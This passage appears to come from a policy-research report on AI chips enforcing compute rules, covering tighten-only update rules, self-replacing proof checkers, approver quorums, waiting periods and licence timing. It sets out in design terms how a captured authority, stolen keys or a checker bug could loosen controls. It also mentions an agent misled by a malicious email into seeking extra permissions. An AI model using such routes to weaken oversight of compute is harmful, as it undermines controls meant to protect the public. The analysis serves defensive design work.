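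The restriction may do less harm for compute caps than these examples suggest. If developers need about 180 times less compute for the same result after five years, as Epoch AI's estimate implies, a cap that tracks the same level of capability would have to fall from 10^26 to about 5.6 × 10^23, and every step of that reduction would be a tightening. A designer could allow for counting errors by setting the first cap somewhat too high, though the chips would then permit more than they should until the authority lowered it.

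### Comparing two whole rulesets

A device can compare two caps just by comparing two numbers. Complicated rulesets are harder to compare, because each may permit infinitely many actions. Most recent work on this problem is about AI agents, whose permissions change often.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that limits which tools an agent may use and with what inputs. As the agent works, a language model drafts changes to the policy. That model may have read a malicious email with instructions to grant extra permissions, so Progent checks each draft. It translates the old and new policies into logical formulas and uses a *solver*, a program that looks for values that make a formula true, to find out whether the new policy permits any tool call that the old one blocks. If it doesn't, Progent applies the change automatically. Otherwise, the change needs approval from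 a person or from rules the user has set.

A device that accepts only tightening updates must reject any update that permits something the old rules did not. *Progent* applies this test in its formal definition and algorithm, which treat a change as an expansion unless the old set of permitted calls contains the new one. An early passage in the paper is looser and calls a change an expansion only if the new set is "strictly larger" than the old one. Under that definition, replacing a compute cap with a capability test would not be an expansion, since neither set contains the other.

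The power to loosen rules can be essential even if it is rarely used. Only 6% of the changes in Progent's tests were expansions, but in the paper's main example, an agent has to open an email to find out what the user wants done, and it cannot do any of that work until somebody approves more tools.

A different approach is to compare rulesets part by part. David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, consider an agent that tests a client's website for security flaws. A contract lists the targets it may approach, the actions it may take, its budgets (such as 10,000 web requests) and where it may send its findings. A new contract *refines* an old one if it meets seven conditions:

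1. It covers no additional targets.
2. It allows no additional types of action.
3. It forbids everything that the old contract forbade.
4. It raises no budget.
5. It allows no additional disclosures.
6. It keeps track of every resource that the old contract tracked.
7. It measures costs and data flows in exactly the same way.

David and colleagues proved that any sequence of actions that satisfies the new contract also satisfies the old one, and checked the proof in Lean. The proof has to cover sequences because a budget depends on what the agent has already done. The seven conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. For example, a counter that never records less than the old one would also keep the budget at least as strict, but the seventh condition rules it out.

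### When the comparison is hard

*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) shows how easily a comparison can go wrong. It studies changes to agents' tools, each of which has a formal description of the inputs it accepts. A new version of one tool, which runs commands on a user's computer, added an input that lets the agent choose which *shell* (the program that interprets commands) runs them. All the old requests still worked, but a user's limits on commands for one shell might not make sense in another.

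Normal software practice is a poor guide to making rules stricter. Software engineers call a change "compatible" if the new version still accepts everything the old one did, or Allow(old) ⊆ Allow(new). Stricter rules require the reverse, Allow(new) ⊆ Allow(old). In releases from 39 public tool servers, Ameur and colleagues found 580 compatible changes, 412 of which widened what some input could do.

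No program can decide this inclusion correctly for every pair of descriptions. In a test with known answers, an existing checker wrongly reported an inclusion for 37 of 314 pairs that had none. Ameur and colleagues cut these errors to 9 by fixing one cause, then to zero on that test by adding a random search for counterexamples. The improved checker returned "unknown" in 17 cases.

An earlier version of their own rule also mistakenly accepted 27 of 330 changes that widened an agent's power, 24 of them because the new description removed an input. Removing an input can leave the choice of value to whoever runs the tool, even though it looks like a restriction.

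*When Answering Is Administering* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) proved that a system with no record of who wrote each rule can safely accept only updates that keep every blocked action blocked, and that such records would also let each party lift its own restrictions. Even when an exact check is possible, patterns in the rules can make it slow. The paper proved that checking a deletion exactly is coNP-hard once the patterns mix different kinds of wildcard, and no known method for coNP-hard problems stays fast on every large case.

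Comparing rulesets is even harder if rules can be arbitrary programs. David and colleagues show that no general procedure can predict whether a program in a sufficiently powerful language will ever attempt a forbidden action. A chip that compares rulesets therefore needs them to be written in a limited language.

When a comparison fails or gives no answer, most of these agent systems can ask someone to decide. A tighten-only device has to reject the update, because if the authority could approve exceptions, so could anyone who captured the authority. In an artificial benchmark, the corrected rule from Ameur and colleagues required approval for 123 of the 270 changes that widened nothing. A tighten-only device with the same rule would have rejected all 123, or 46% of the harmless changes.

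The authority could avoid some of these refusals by doing the difficult search on its own computers and sending the device a proof of the inclusion. The device would then only need to check the proof, as with proof-carrying code. But a bug in the proof checker could let a captured authority loosen the rules. Adding conditions with "and" requires neither the search nor the proof, so it is the best choice for a first device.

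### What a captured authority could still do

As long as the test works, a captured authority cannot sign a ruleset that permits everything and install it on its own chips. It also cannot give a favoured owner an exemption that the original ruleset lacks. For hardware meant to prevent dangerous AI training, this is a great deal of protection.

But most of the abuses that Aarne and Petrie describe involve restricting other people. A ruleset that slows down chips used mainly by one country would pass the test. So would a ruleset that permits nothing, because the empty set is a subset of every set. An authority could also reach a total ban gradually, through restrictions that each look reasonable.

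Owners could protect themselves from malicious updates by declining them, but then they could decline every other restriction too. If licences force owners to update, a tighten-only rule makes some attacks worse. A government that recovers a stolen key can restore the old rules on an ordinary updatable device, but nobody can restore them on a tighten-only device. A thief who could sign updates and issue licences could therefore disable a whole fleet permanently, or demand a ransom for not doing so.

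An honest mistake could have the same effect. If an engineer typed 10^16 instead of 10^26, every chip that installed the update would have a cap ten billion times too low, which one H100 could reach in about ten seconds.

An authority could also use strict rules as leverage without stopping any work. It could require owners to send it a copy before they may train a model. This formally counts as tightening, because the device permits fewer runs than before. Wu and colleagues similarly allow a new policy to require extra evidence before an action goes ahead. A tighten-only rule therefore does not stop an authority from making owners report to it.

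A baseline ruleset would limit the damage. Aarne and Petrie suggest that it could allow any computation on small enough clusters, or the use of particular models that an authority has once approved as safe. They also warn that it would be very hard to build into early devices.

*Agenra* (2026), a language for setting AI agents' permissions, suggests a related safeguard. A change to the permissions must not allow any forbidden effects, and it must also keep every declared workflow working. An AI chip could have a similar list of work that no update may block. Designers could also set a fixed minimum and maximum for an adjustable number, which would have caught the engineer's typing error.

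### Rules that require the device to act

A specification may include duties as well as bans. It might require a chip to shut down when it receives an alarm, or to erase its secret keys when someone opens the enclosure. The tightening test covers only what the device permits, so a ban can pass even if it makes a duty impossible. For example, an update might forbid all changes to the memory that holds the keys, supposedly to protect them. The update would pass because the device would permit less than before, but the device could no longer erase the keys during an attack.

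The difficulty comes partly from how these devices enforce rules. The monitor that David and colleagues describe can allow or block an action, but it cannot start one. It can enforce only rules that are broken at a definite moment, such as "never exceed the budget". A rule such as "shut down eventually" has no such moment, because the shutdown might still happen later. A deadline would make a violation easy to recognise, but the monitor still could not start the shutdown.

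Designers can turn some duties into bans. For example, the ruleset could permit computation only while the chip keeps receiving a signal that all is well, instead of requiring a shutdown after an alarm. An update that blocked incoming signals would then stop the chip instead of disabling the alarm. The licences that act as a dead man's switch use the same idea.

A duty to erase a key or send a report is harder to express in this way. The root would need a separate test to stop updates from removing the duty or banning any action it requires. New duties also need scrutiny. For example, a duty to send reports would make the device release data it did not previously release, so an authority should not be able to add one just by calling it a stricter rule.

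### Changes in how a device measures

A rule can become looser without any change to its text. A limit of 10^26 operations, for example, depends on what the device counts as an operation. If new firmware stopped counting calculations on 8-bit numbers, a developer using them could train a much larger model under the same limit.

This is why David and colleagues require a refined contract to measure costs the same way the old one did. Wu and colleagues similarly tie each version number to a policy's meaning as well as its wording, so any change in meaning needs a new number. On a tighten-only device, the inclusion check has to compare the runs that each ruleset actually permits, not the counters' readings.

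Making the counter unchangeable would achieve this, but would also make its errors permanent. A better option might be to add a new counter alongside the old one and require both readings to stay below the cap. The new counter would count operations that the old one missed, and the old one would still apply if the new one missed some, perhaps because somebody had tampered with it. The authority could then correct undercounting without gaining any power to loosen the cap, but it could not correct double counting.

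Some measurements can change without an update to the device. A rule may rely on location servers, or on an AI model that classifies training runs, and whoever runs them can change their outputs. Ameur and colleagues found the same limit with software tools. None of the rules they tested detected when a tool's behavior changed but its description stayed the same.

### Updates that may only loosen the rules

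Aarne and Petrie describe the opposite ratchet, in which updates can only loosen the rules. After a *loosen-only update*, every action that was permitted before is still permitted, or Allow(old) ⊆ Allow(new). Owners would not have to worry that a later update might slow their chips or force them to report to someone.

Making all updates optional is a simple way to get roughly the same effect as a formal rule that updates can only loosen restrictions, since owners will install only the updates that benefit them. However, an owner might still accept a new restriction in exchange for something else.

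The drawback is that nobody can force owners to repair a flaw. If the original firmware fails to block something it should have, an owner who benefits from the flaw can keep that firmware. Aarne and Petrie also point out that an authority could not add new kinds of control later, even if it needed them. They consider this unreasonable in many cases, because it would often be better to start with permissive rules and add restrictions as evidence of danger appears.

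| | Tighten-only | Loosen-only |
|---|---|---|
| Main fear it answers | Someone will weaken the rules to do something dangerous | Someone will use the rules to control or punish owners |
| Worst ruleset a captured authority could impose | One that permits nothing | One that permits everything |
| Errors that stay forever | Rules that are too strict | Rules that are too lax |
| Sensible starting point | Fairly permissive | Very restrictive |

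Aarne and Petrie describe one situation in which rules that can only be loosened might make sense. Suppose a major incident convinces governments that advanced AI is dangerous, but nobody knows exactly how dangerous. New chips could start with a ban on every computation above a moderate size, and the authority could add exceptions for kinds of work as people showed them to be safe. At first, the restricted chips would go only to data centres that run approved models. Research would move to these chips gradually, after a pause in the most advanced work.

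In this scenario, owners would also have a reason to install some updates they might otherwise ignore. Chips used for research could share an advanced model only with devices that can prove they have newer firmware. An owner who wanted the model would have to install the update, including any repairs in it. This would not work on owners who already had everything they needed.

The plan becomes weaker as AI methods improve, because computations below the original threshold could become dangerous and a loosen-only authority could not lower the threshold. Aarne and Petrie reply that older chips without any enforcement would create the same problem anyway. Their point is fair while such chips are common, but it becomes less convincing as they wear out.

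It can also be hard to tell whether a change loosens the rules. *Agenra* warns that a more permissive change can break a legitimate workflow if an early step uses up a permission that a later step needs. Suppose an agent has two single-use permissions, the first to delete file B and the second to delete file A, and the system uses the first one on the list that fits. If someone widens the first permission to cover either file, an agent that deletes A first uses up that permission and can no longer delete B. A device with budgets or single-use permissions would therefore have to check which whole sequences of actions an update newly allows and which it newly blocks.

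Dalrymple's proposed irreversible commitments are more selective than a tighten-only or loosen-only rule. If an authority gave up the power to restrict certain activities, owners would have the protection of a loosen-only rule for those activities, but the authority could still tighten the rules on everything else.

Requiring every update to be both tighten-only and loosen-only would in effect make the ruleset permanent, because no update could change what is permitted. It is more practical to allow changes in both directions but make loosening harder, as *Progent* does by requiring approval only for changes that expand what is permitted. On a chip, loosening could require more approvers or a longer waiting period than tightening. The authority could then correct a counter that counts everything twice, but someone who gained control of enough approvers could use the same procedure to raise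 the cap.

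## Can the checker and the update procedure themselves be replaced safely?

A limit on updates depends on the program that checks updates against it, and that program may itself need replacing. Usually, approvers sign the replacement, but then anyone who gains control of the approvers can replace the checker too. Since some enforcement hardware would check proofs anyway, a proof might replace the signature. The device would accept a new checker from anyone who could prove that it is no more lenient than the old one.

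### A proof in place of a signature

Under this scheme, the old checker examines a proof of the following claim about the new one:

*for every x, if New accepts x as a proof of a statement φ, then there is some p that Old accepts as a proof of φ.*

The new checker may read proofs in a different format, and the proofs may be far shorter. But it can't accept any statement that couldn't be proved to the old checker, so the scheme amounts to a tighten-only rule for checkers. There would be no key to steal, and an untrusted AI system could write both the new checker and the proof.

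"Out of reach" here means out of reach in principle. In practice, the old checker might have needed a proof too long for the device to read, so a faster checker could let the device approve work it could not approve before. This looks like a loosening to an outside observer, but it is harmless as long as the specification is right, because each newly approved action has a proof that it meets the same specification.

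### How Milawa replaces its own checker

Milawa is a theorem prover, a program that helps people find proofs and checks them. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes how it extends its own checker in this way. Its core, or kernel, is 1,700 lines of Lisp code, and the first 800 define a simple proof checker. The logic is also simple and deals with recursive functions on whole numbers, symbols and pairs.

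One of the kernel's four commands, called "switch", replaces the checker:

1. The user defines the new checker as a function in Milawa's logic. The logic doubles as a programming language, so the definition is both something to reason about and a program to run.
2. The user states the claim above for this function, which Davis and Myreen call the *fidelity claim*. "Old" always means the original checker, even after several replacements, so small departures cannot add up.
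3. The checker now in use tests a proof of the claim.
4. If the proof passes, the kernel runs the new function on all later proofs, including the proof for the next replacement.

Milawa makes ten such replacements, from level 1 to level 11. Level 2 adds 26 basic rules of logic, one of which replaces eight level 1 steps with a single step. By level 11, the "checker" can run whole proof-finding strategies as a single step. Davis and Myreen show the effect by building one moderately difficult proof at each level.

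| Level | Size of the proof (million pairs) | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | too large to build | – |
| 2 | 8,289 | 8.7 hours |
| 3 | 4,310 | 1.5 hours |
| 7 | 222 | 31 minutes |
| 11 | 27 | 2.7 minutes |

Replacing the checker takes a lot of storage and computing time. The proof for level 2 alone takes up 1.7 gigabytes, and a full run through all the levels took five days on the slower of two systems. That would be a heavy load for a small guarantee processor, but only when the checker changed.

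According to Milawa's page on Kookamara, Davis used the finished prover only to find the soundness proofs, and wrote them out in a form the first checker could process. This avoids circularity, because nobody has to trust the finished prover until the first checker has accepted the chain of proofs that leads to it.

### What still needs trust

Trusting Milawa therefore requires trusting only its kernel. Davis and Myreen used a separate theorem prover, HOL4, to prove that Milawa's logic yields only true statements, that the kernel follows the logic, and that about 8,200 machine instructions run the kernel correctly. Building and verifying everything took about four person-years.

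The work uncovered no soundness bugs, but it did uncover two minor bugs of other kinds, both also present in the text of Davis's dissertation. Many careful people had read that code, which its author had written to be obviously correct. The result is encouraging for a checker in read-only memory. Four person-years is little compared with the cost of designing a chip, and such work can catch errors that reviewers miss.

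Davis and Myreen also list what a determined sceptic could still doubt:

- HOL4 itself, or the software and hardware that ran it;
- their model of how the processor behaves;
- the operating system, which handles input and output;
- the definitions in the final theorem, which might not express what they intended.

A chip could do without an ordinary operating system, but its designers would face the other doubts and have to add the chip's sensors and clock.

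The code that runs can also differ from the checker that somebody proved correct. Milawa avoids this problem by compiling each new checker itself, on verified machine code. A chip that received a ready-made binary would need a proof about the binary. *Metamath Zero* (2019), which presents another prover designed to verify itself, describes an early example of the problem. In 2006 John Harrison verified a model of the core of HOL Light, a prover written in OCaml, but not OCaml itself. He pointed out that someone could make the real program unsound by altering text strings it relied on.

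### Why a stronger logic cannot pass

A new checker can be faster or more convenient than the old one, but it can't be logically stronger. To see why, write □φ for "the old checker accepts some proof of φ". Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) applies to any consistent system whose axioms a program can list and which can handle basic arithmetic. Such a system cannot prove

¬□(0 = 1),

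which expresses its own consistency. Martin Löb generalised this in 1955:

*if the system proves □φ → φ, then it proves φ.*

A system can prove "if φ is provable in this system, then φ is true" only if it can prove φ. Gödel's result is the case where φ is 0 = 1.

Suppose the designers of a device trust its logic and want to add an axiom that the logic is consistent. The new checker would then accept a statement that the old one cannot prove. The fidelity claim would therefore be false, and a sound checker will never accept a proof of that claim. The same is true for any axiom that adds new theorems.

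Milawa requires a proof that any statement the new checker accepts was already provable. An exact copy passes easily, because the original accepts every proof that the copy accepts. Requiring a proof that whatever the new checker accepts is *true* would not work. The old checker would then need to prove, among other things, that the new one never accepts 0 = 1. By Gödel's theorem it can't prove that even about an exact copy of itself, so the device would reject every replacement.

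Logicians who want to show that a system is sound therefore work in a stronger one. HOL4's logic is stronger than Milawa's. Davis and Myreen recount that Harrison had to add an axiom to HOL to prove ordinary HOL consistent. Somebody could then ask for a proof that the stronger system is consistent, and at some point people have to decide to trust the axioms. An authority will have to approve any new axiom that a device gains.

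This limit probably matters little for the rules designers have in mind. Showing that a program stays within a FLOP budget takes only modest mathematics, and a designer could start with axioms strong enough for almost everything mathematicians do. The limit matters more for an AI system that must decide for itself whether to trust another one.

### Systems that approve their successors

An AI agent might build similar or slightly better versions of itself, which build further versions in turn. Researchers call this *tiling*, after the repeating pattern (LessWrong, *Tiling agents*). *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, 2013) analyses an agent that acts only if it can prove, in some theory T, that the action serves its goal. The agent is deciding whether to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory.

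1. The agent can't predict each of the successor's actions. It knows only that the successor will have a proof in T that each action is good.
2. To approve the successor, the agent has to get from "T proves that this action is good" to "this action is good".
3. By Löb's theorem, T allows that step only for actions that T already proves to be good.
4. The agent would therefore have to examine every action in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a successor.

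The agent could approve a successor with a weaker theory, because T can prove some weaker theories sound. But that successor could only approve one with a still weaker theory, so each generation would lose some of its power to reason. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle, though they thought these only partly resolved the underlying puzzle.

Enforcement hardware can avoid the problem by verifying only that the new checker will accept nothing that lacks a proof under the old rules. The device doesn't have to verify that the new checker's decisions are good, because the designers decided before manufacture that such proofs were good enough. The drawback is that the device can never adopt a better logic without outside approval.

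### When the old checker has a bug

This section has so far assumed that the old checker works correctly, but the most urgent reason to replace a checker is that it doesn't work correctly. *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* (2019), from the same project as *Metamath Zero*, points out that if a prover has a bug, somebody may exploit it to prove that the prover has no bugs. If one prover verifies another, people still have to trust the verifier, even when the two are the same program.

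Suppose a device's checker accepts a false proof that 0 = 1, as Lean's kernel did in July 2026. Any claim can be proved from 0 = 1, including the fidelity claim for a replacement checker that accepts everything, so the device could approve that replacement. It could also approve a correct repair, since a checker that differs only in rejecting the false proof is stricter. The device's approval therefore would not show whether a replacement was a correct repair.

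The power to replace the checker also makes the bug more dangerous. On a device without that power, an attacker could get forbidden programs accepted until the update authority sent a fix. If a proof alone is enough to replace the checker, the attacker can install a checker that accepts forbidden programs and refuses all future replacements.

As with tighten-only updates, the device would reject any repair to a checker that is too strict. If the old checker wrongly rejects every proof of some statement, the fidelity claim is false for any new checker that accepts a proof of that statement.

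A valid proof also doesn't guarantee that the device will remain useful. Davis and Myreen remark that it would be perfectly safe to install a checker that accepts no proofs. On a chip, such a checker would stop all work that needed a proof, and it could never be replaced, because the checker in use has to approve its own replacement. A designer could keep the original checker in the fixed root and let it approve replacements too. However, Petrie and Aarne warn that if a fixed fallback has a security flaw, nobody can patch it without the users' cooperation. An attacker could therefore use a bug in the original checker to replace later checkers for as long as the device lasted.

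It would be better to require both a proof and the approvers' signatures. An attacker would then need a bug as well as the keys, while an honest authority could still fix a checker that was too lenient. The authority couldn't fix a checker that was too strict unless the designers allowed signatures alone for that purpose, which would let a captured authority bypass the proof. How much protection the proof adds depends on how hard it is to find a bug in the checker. It could add a lot for a checker of a few hundred lines with a verified implementation, but would add much less for one as complicated as Lean's kernel, which had a run of soundness bugs in 2026.

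A correct proof also carries over every mistake in the old rules. Milawa's logic starts from 56 axioms. If one of them had been false, all eleven levels would have inherited the error, each with a valid proof that it was faithful to the original. Similarly, if a chip's specification omits calculations on 8-bit numbers from its count, a new checker can be provably equivalent to the old one and still fail to count them. Someone needs the power to say that the old rules were wrong, so the device also needs a procedure for deciding who that is.

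### Can a rule for changing rules change itself?

Dalrymple wants a quorum to be able to change the quorum itself, and lawyers have argued over whether such a rule makes sense. Suppose a constitution says an amendment is valid only if three-quarters of the states ratify it, and three-quarters then ratify an amendment that lowers the requirement to two-thirds. The Danish jurist Alf Ross treated this as a deduction from the premise that an amendment needs three-quarters of the states to the conclusion that two-thirds are enough. Since the conclusion contradicts the premise, Ross held that the new rule cannot get its validity from the old one.

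Suber (1990), in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law*, agrees that self-amendment is contradictory but denies that this makes it unlawful. Amendment rules have been used to amend themselves in 47 of the 50 American states, and hardly anyone objected. Suber argues that a law is valid because the people and officials of a country accept it, and they can accept something illogical. Ross's solution was an unwritten higher rule that authorises such changes and that nobody can change. Suber calls this rule fictitious and unnecessary.

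A device has no such difficulty, because it doesn't deduce the new rule from the old one. It compares the signatures on an update with the list of approvers in its memory, and if enough match, it overwrites the list with a new one, which applies from then on. But if the code that makes the comparison is in the fixed root, no update can change it. A chip can therefore have an unchangeable higher rule like Ross's, though in constitutional law such a rule may be a fiction.

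A chip's root is also more permanent than anything in law. Suber argues that a clause declaring itself unamendable will eventually fail, because a later generation can stop accepting it. A chip will keep applying its root even if people no longer accept it.

A device must check an update against its current list of approvers before adopting a new list. If it used the list inside the update, anyone could name themselves as the sole approver and then sign. *The Cognitive Continuity Test* (He and Yu, 2026) applies the same principle to changes in the memory and rules of long-running AI agents. Under its approach, the existing rules must authorise any change, and permission to amend the rules does not cover those marked as unamendable.

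He and Yu also prove that a test that examines only the result of a change cannot tell whether the change was authorised. In their artificial benchmark, a method that compared how similar the old and new states looked accepted 60% of the invalid changes. An auditor checking whether a chip's approvers are legitimate therefore needs the signed record of every change to the list of approvers, because a thief could have installed a list that looks normal.

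### Whether an authority can bind itself

Suber uses a distinction that philosophers developed for the puzzle of whether a god could make a stone it couldn't lift. A *continuing* power can do anything at any time except permanently limit itself, while a *self-embracing* power can permanently limit itself but has less power afterwards. People in Britain have disputed whether Parliament could irrevocably abolish the House of Lords, and the answer may depend on which kind of power Parliament has.

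Chip designers can choose which of these powers the approvers have. If the root checks only that the current approvers signed each update, their power is close to continuing, and any promise they write into the firmware lasts only until they sign something different. If the current firmware can also reject the next update, their power is self-embracing, and they can rule out some kinds of update forever. Dalrymple's irreversible commitments need something like this. But someone who captured the approvers' authority for a single day could use the same power to make their own rules permanent.

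The difference is smaller than it looks, because even under the simpler design a thief could replace the list of approvers and lock out the rightful ones. A designer could put some protection in the root, such as a minimum number of approvers or a few permanent approvers. But no update could then remove the permanent approvers, even if they misbehaved.

### Changing the list of approvers

The main reason to allow changes is that keys can be stolen. Suppose there are five approvers, any three of whom can sign an update, and each one's key has an independent 5% chance of being stolen in any year. If nobody can replace a stolen key, the chance that thieves hold at least three after five years is about 8%. If the approvers notice each theft and replace the key by the end of the year, the chance falls to about 0.6%. The 5% is invented, but replacing keys would greatly reduce the risk at any similar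 rate.

A temporary majority of approvers can make itself permanent. If any three of the five approvers can change the list of approvers, they can expel the other two and appoint allies. With a fixed list, those three would lose control as soon as one of them changed sides.

Designers could therefore require more signatures for changing the list than for a routine update, say six of seven instead of four. But Petrie and Aarne would let an update change either the list or the program that counts the signatures. If a routine update can replace that program, four approvers can install a version that requires only four signatures to change the list, and then change it. Suber describes a similar manoeuvre in law, the "see-saw method", in which people use one amendment procedure to alter a second and then use the second to alter the first. To stop four approvers from doing this, the root has to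 keep the list and the counting program in memory that routine updates cannot write to. Changing the six-signature requirement also has to take six signatures.

Former approvers are also a risk because they may still have their old keys. If an owner could reset a device to its factory settings, the old list of approvers would return and the old keys would work again, so rollback protection has to cover the list as well as the rules. Even that doesn't protect a chip that sits in a warehouse for two years while the list changes twice. When it powers on, it still has the original list. It can update to the current one if the approvers on each list signed the next, but anyone who has since obtained enough of the original keys can sign a false successor, which would pass the same check as the real one.

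Aarne and Petrie suggest a remedy for the related problem of approvers who secretly sign two conflicting updates. Each approver's key could sit inside a protected device that gives everything it signs a serial number and never signs two conflicting versions. Such a device could also erase its key after signing a new list, which would protect the chip in the warehouse. They leave the details to further research. Petrie and Aarne note that showing an approver did *not* sign something would probably take evidence from every device that holds the key. Backup copies protect against losing the key, but each one adds a device that must supply this evidence.

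## What does a waiting period before an update buy, and what does it cost?

Replacing a stolen key helps only if somebody notices the theft in time. A *waiting period* makes that more likely. After the approvers sign an update, they publish it, and devices do not run it until a fixed time has passed. But the delay also applies to urgent repairs.

### What people can do while they wait

During the wait, outsiders can inspect the update, object to it, press for it to be cancelled or move their work elsewhere. Blockchain organisations have the most experience with such delays. In *SoK*, Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024) studied 26 organisations whose token holders vote on changes to smart contracts. Among those with a listed delay between the vote and the change, the most common delay was two days and the longest was seven.

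Some organisations adopted a delay only after a warning. On 7 February 2020, researchers told Maker, a lending service, that an attacker could take over its voting system. Maker switched on a 24-hour delay two weeks later, according to *The Decentralized Financial Crisis* (2020).

Notice is less useful to people who cannot cancel the change. In November 2023 an attacker bought enough voting tokens to propose taking the remaining funds of Indexed Finance, a nearly abandoned investment service. A founder called for votes against the proposal, which narrowly failed. Six days later a second attacker bought enough tokens to outvote the members. But the members had already proposed locking the money away forever, and their proposal would take effect first. Feichtinger and colleagues report that the attacker settled for about $10,000.

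A chip's owner who wants a malicious update can deliver it to the chip and block the message cancelling it. The chip should therefore require a second signed message after the waiting period, confirming that the update still stands. A thief with the approvers' keys could sign that message too, so someone else would have to sign it, such as whoever issues the licences.

Inspectors also need to see the whole update. Dalrymple wants policies to be public but would let them include confidential data for safety tests, and outsiders could not check that data.

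A waiting period on chips can also keep a state from gaining an advantage by updating late. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that secretly delays installing a stricter ruleset until its rivals have installed it, so that for a while only its own chips can break the new rules. The delay gives the state no advantage if the new ruleset takes effect everywhere on one date and licences for the old one end on that date.

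### Whether owners and the public can exit

On a rollup, the main purpose of a delay is to let users leave with their money. L2BEAT sets different minimum periods for its two higher ratings:

| Rating | Who is proposing the upgrade | Minimum time for users to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | The security council | None |
| Stage 1 | Anyone else | 7 days |
| Stage 2 | Anyone, including a vote of token holders | 30 days, except for bugs that the system itself can detect |

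Withdrawing money takes time, which leaves users less of the waiting period to decide whether to accept an update. IPTF, an Ethereum privacy group, cites a 2025 analysis in which 86% of 129 projects allowed instant upgrades, which give users no time to withdraw first.

Even 30 days may be too short. In *Beyond Stage 2*, Tom Lehman, a co-founder of a rollup company, estimates that withdrawing one asset during a mass exit would cost $30. If three million users each held ten assets, withdrawing them all would cost $900 million. An attacker could start a hostile upgrade for a small fee, then demand slightly less than $900 million to call it off. Some assets are locked in contracts that release them only once a quarter, so their owners might be unable to withdraw them in time.

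The chance to exit before an update helps a chip owner much less than a rollup user. A rollup user can move ether to the main blockchain, where it is worth the same, but a chip owner cannot move the chip's computing power anywhere else. If one authority controls the rules on all the leading chips, the only alternative is older hardware. Even copying trained models to another machine may be impossible. Dalrymple suggests that devices could encrypt large models during training and release them only after they pass safety tests. An owner who is one month into a three-month training run also could not finish it during a one-week waiting period.

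Advance notice can also give an owner time to do what the update is meant to prevent. Suppose the authority announces that the cap on training runs will fall from 10^26 to 10^25 operations in seven days. An owner with 100,000 H100s, each performing about 10^15 operations per second, could carry out up to 6 × 10^25 operations before the change. Real training is less efficient, but even a third of that total would be double the new cap.

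A waiting period protects the public only if someone who represents its interests can stop the update. If a looser rule lets somebody train a model that helps make a pandemic virus, nobody can opt out of the consequences.

Users may need less notice of updates that cannot remove certain basic protections. *Transfer Rollup Ownership to a Gating Contract*, a proposal for Aztec's current rollup, calls the 30-day delay unnecessarily long and argues that it could be shorter if no upgrade could take away users' ability to leave. On a chip, a baseline ruleset could similarly guarantee that some of the owner's work can always continue, so the owner would need less warning of new restrictions.

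### How a device measures a week

The approvers could backdate an update, so a device should not rely on a date they write into it. If the device instead started counting when the update arrived, a captured authority could send the update privately to one cooperative owner, and the seven days would pass without the public knowing. The blockchain method that Petrie and Aarne suggest for training data would help. The device would accept an update only if its hash had been on a public blockchain for seven days. Because a hash does not reveal the file, the device would also need signed statements from independent archives that they had published all of it.

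To enforce a waiting period, the device has to track how much time has passed. Someone who wants a looser ruleset early may try to make its clock run fast, while an owner whose licence is about to expire may try to make it run slow.

| Method | How to end a wait early | How to postpone an expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Clock on the chip | Make it run fast | Make it run slow, or cut its power |
| Counter of processor cycles | Run the processor faster | Leave the chip idle |
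| Signed time broadcasts | Get the sender to sign a future date | Keep new broadcasts from reaching the chip |

A clock on the chip needs its own power supply, and heat or a change in voltage can make it run fast or slow. So the tamper-proof enclosure has to protect the clock and its battery too. If the clock stops, the device should treat the time as unknown and accept no updates until it receives a trustworthy date.

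Cycle counters are simpler, but they count processor cycles, not time, so running a processor 10% faster would shorten a seven-day wait to about 6.4 days. Something similar happened by accident on Arbitrum One, a large rollup that gives people a fixed period to challenge false results. Its developers measured that period in Ethereum blocks and assumed that each block took 13 seconds. When Ethereum later moved to 12-second blocks, the intended seven days shrank to six days and eight hours. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update* also reports that the developers planned to fix this in a later upgrade but left the fix out.

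Signed broadcasts could give the date even to an isolated chip, and the satellite signals that Dalrymple proposes for checking location could carry it. An owner can delay a broadcast but cannot forge a later one, so if the sender is honest, the true date must be no earlier than the one the device receives. A dishonest sender could skip every waiting period by broadcasting next month's date. That would also make current licences appear to have expired, which would shut down the chips.

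Combining these methods is probably best. The device would accept a new date only if several independent senders gave the same date and its own clock showed roughly the same time. If no broadcast arrived for a few days by that clock, the device would stop. An attacker would have to falsify both the broadcasts and the clock, but a failure of either could stop an honest owner's work.

The rule that imposes the waiting period has to be in the fixed root, like the tighten-only test. Otherwise, a captured authority could issue an update that abolishes the waiting period and, once that update took effect, make further changes without waiting.

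### How long a known flaw stays open

After somebody reports a flaw, the longest time that a device can remain exposed to it is

*time to write the repair* + *waiting period* + *longest time a device can run before it must update*.

If the repair takes 14 days to write, the waiting period is 7 days and licences last 90 days, the old version can stay in use for up to 14 + 7 + 90 = 111 days after work on the repair begins. This happens when an owner renews a licence just before the repair takes effect and keeps the old version for another 90 days.

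| Change to the example | Longest exposure |
|---|---|
| None | 111 days |
| No waiting period | 104 days |
| 30-day waiting period | 134 days |
| 30-day licences | 51 days |
| Ten-minute licences | 21 days |

In this example the licence matters far more than the wait. Aarne and Petrie suggest that early devices might have to update every month because people will still be finding bugs. Once the firmware is stable, they suggest, updates might be required less often.

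From the day someone reports the flaw, the issuer could also refuse to issue any licence that runs past day 21, when the repair takes effect. The last 90-day licence would then date from day 0, so the longest exposure would be 90 days and the waiting period would not lengthen it. The short licences might alert attackers that a flaw exists, but would not reveal what it is.

The waiting period matters much more when everything else is fast. Lean's developers had a fix for one bug an hour after it was reported. If a repair took one hour and licences lasted ten minutes, a seven-day wait would account for 99% of the exposure.

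Publishing a repair can also make the flaw more dangerous, because anyone can compare the old and new versions to see what changed, then exploit the flaw on every device still in the waiting period. The formula for the length of the exposure doesn't account for how many people know how to exploit the flaw.

### Compound: a repair that had to wait

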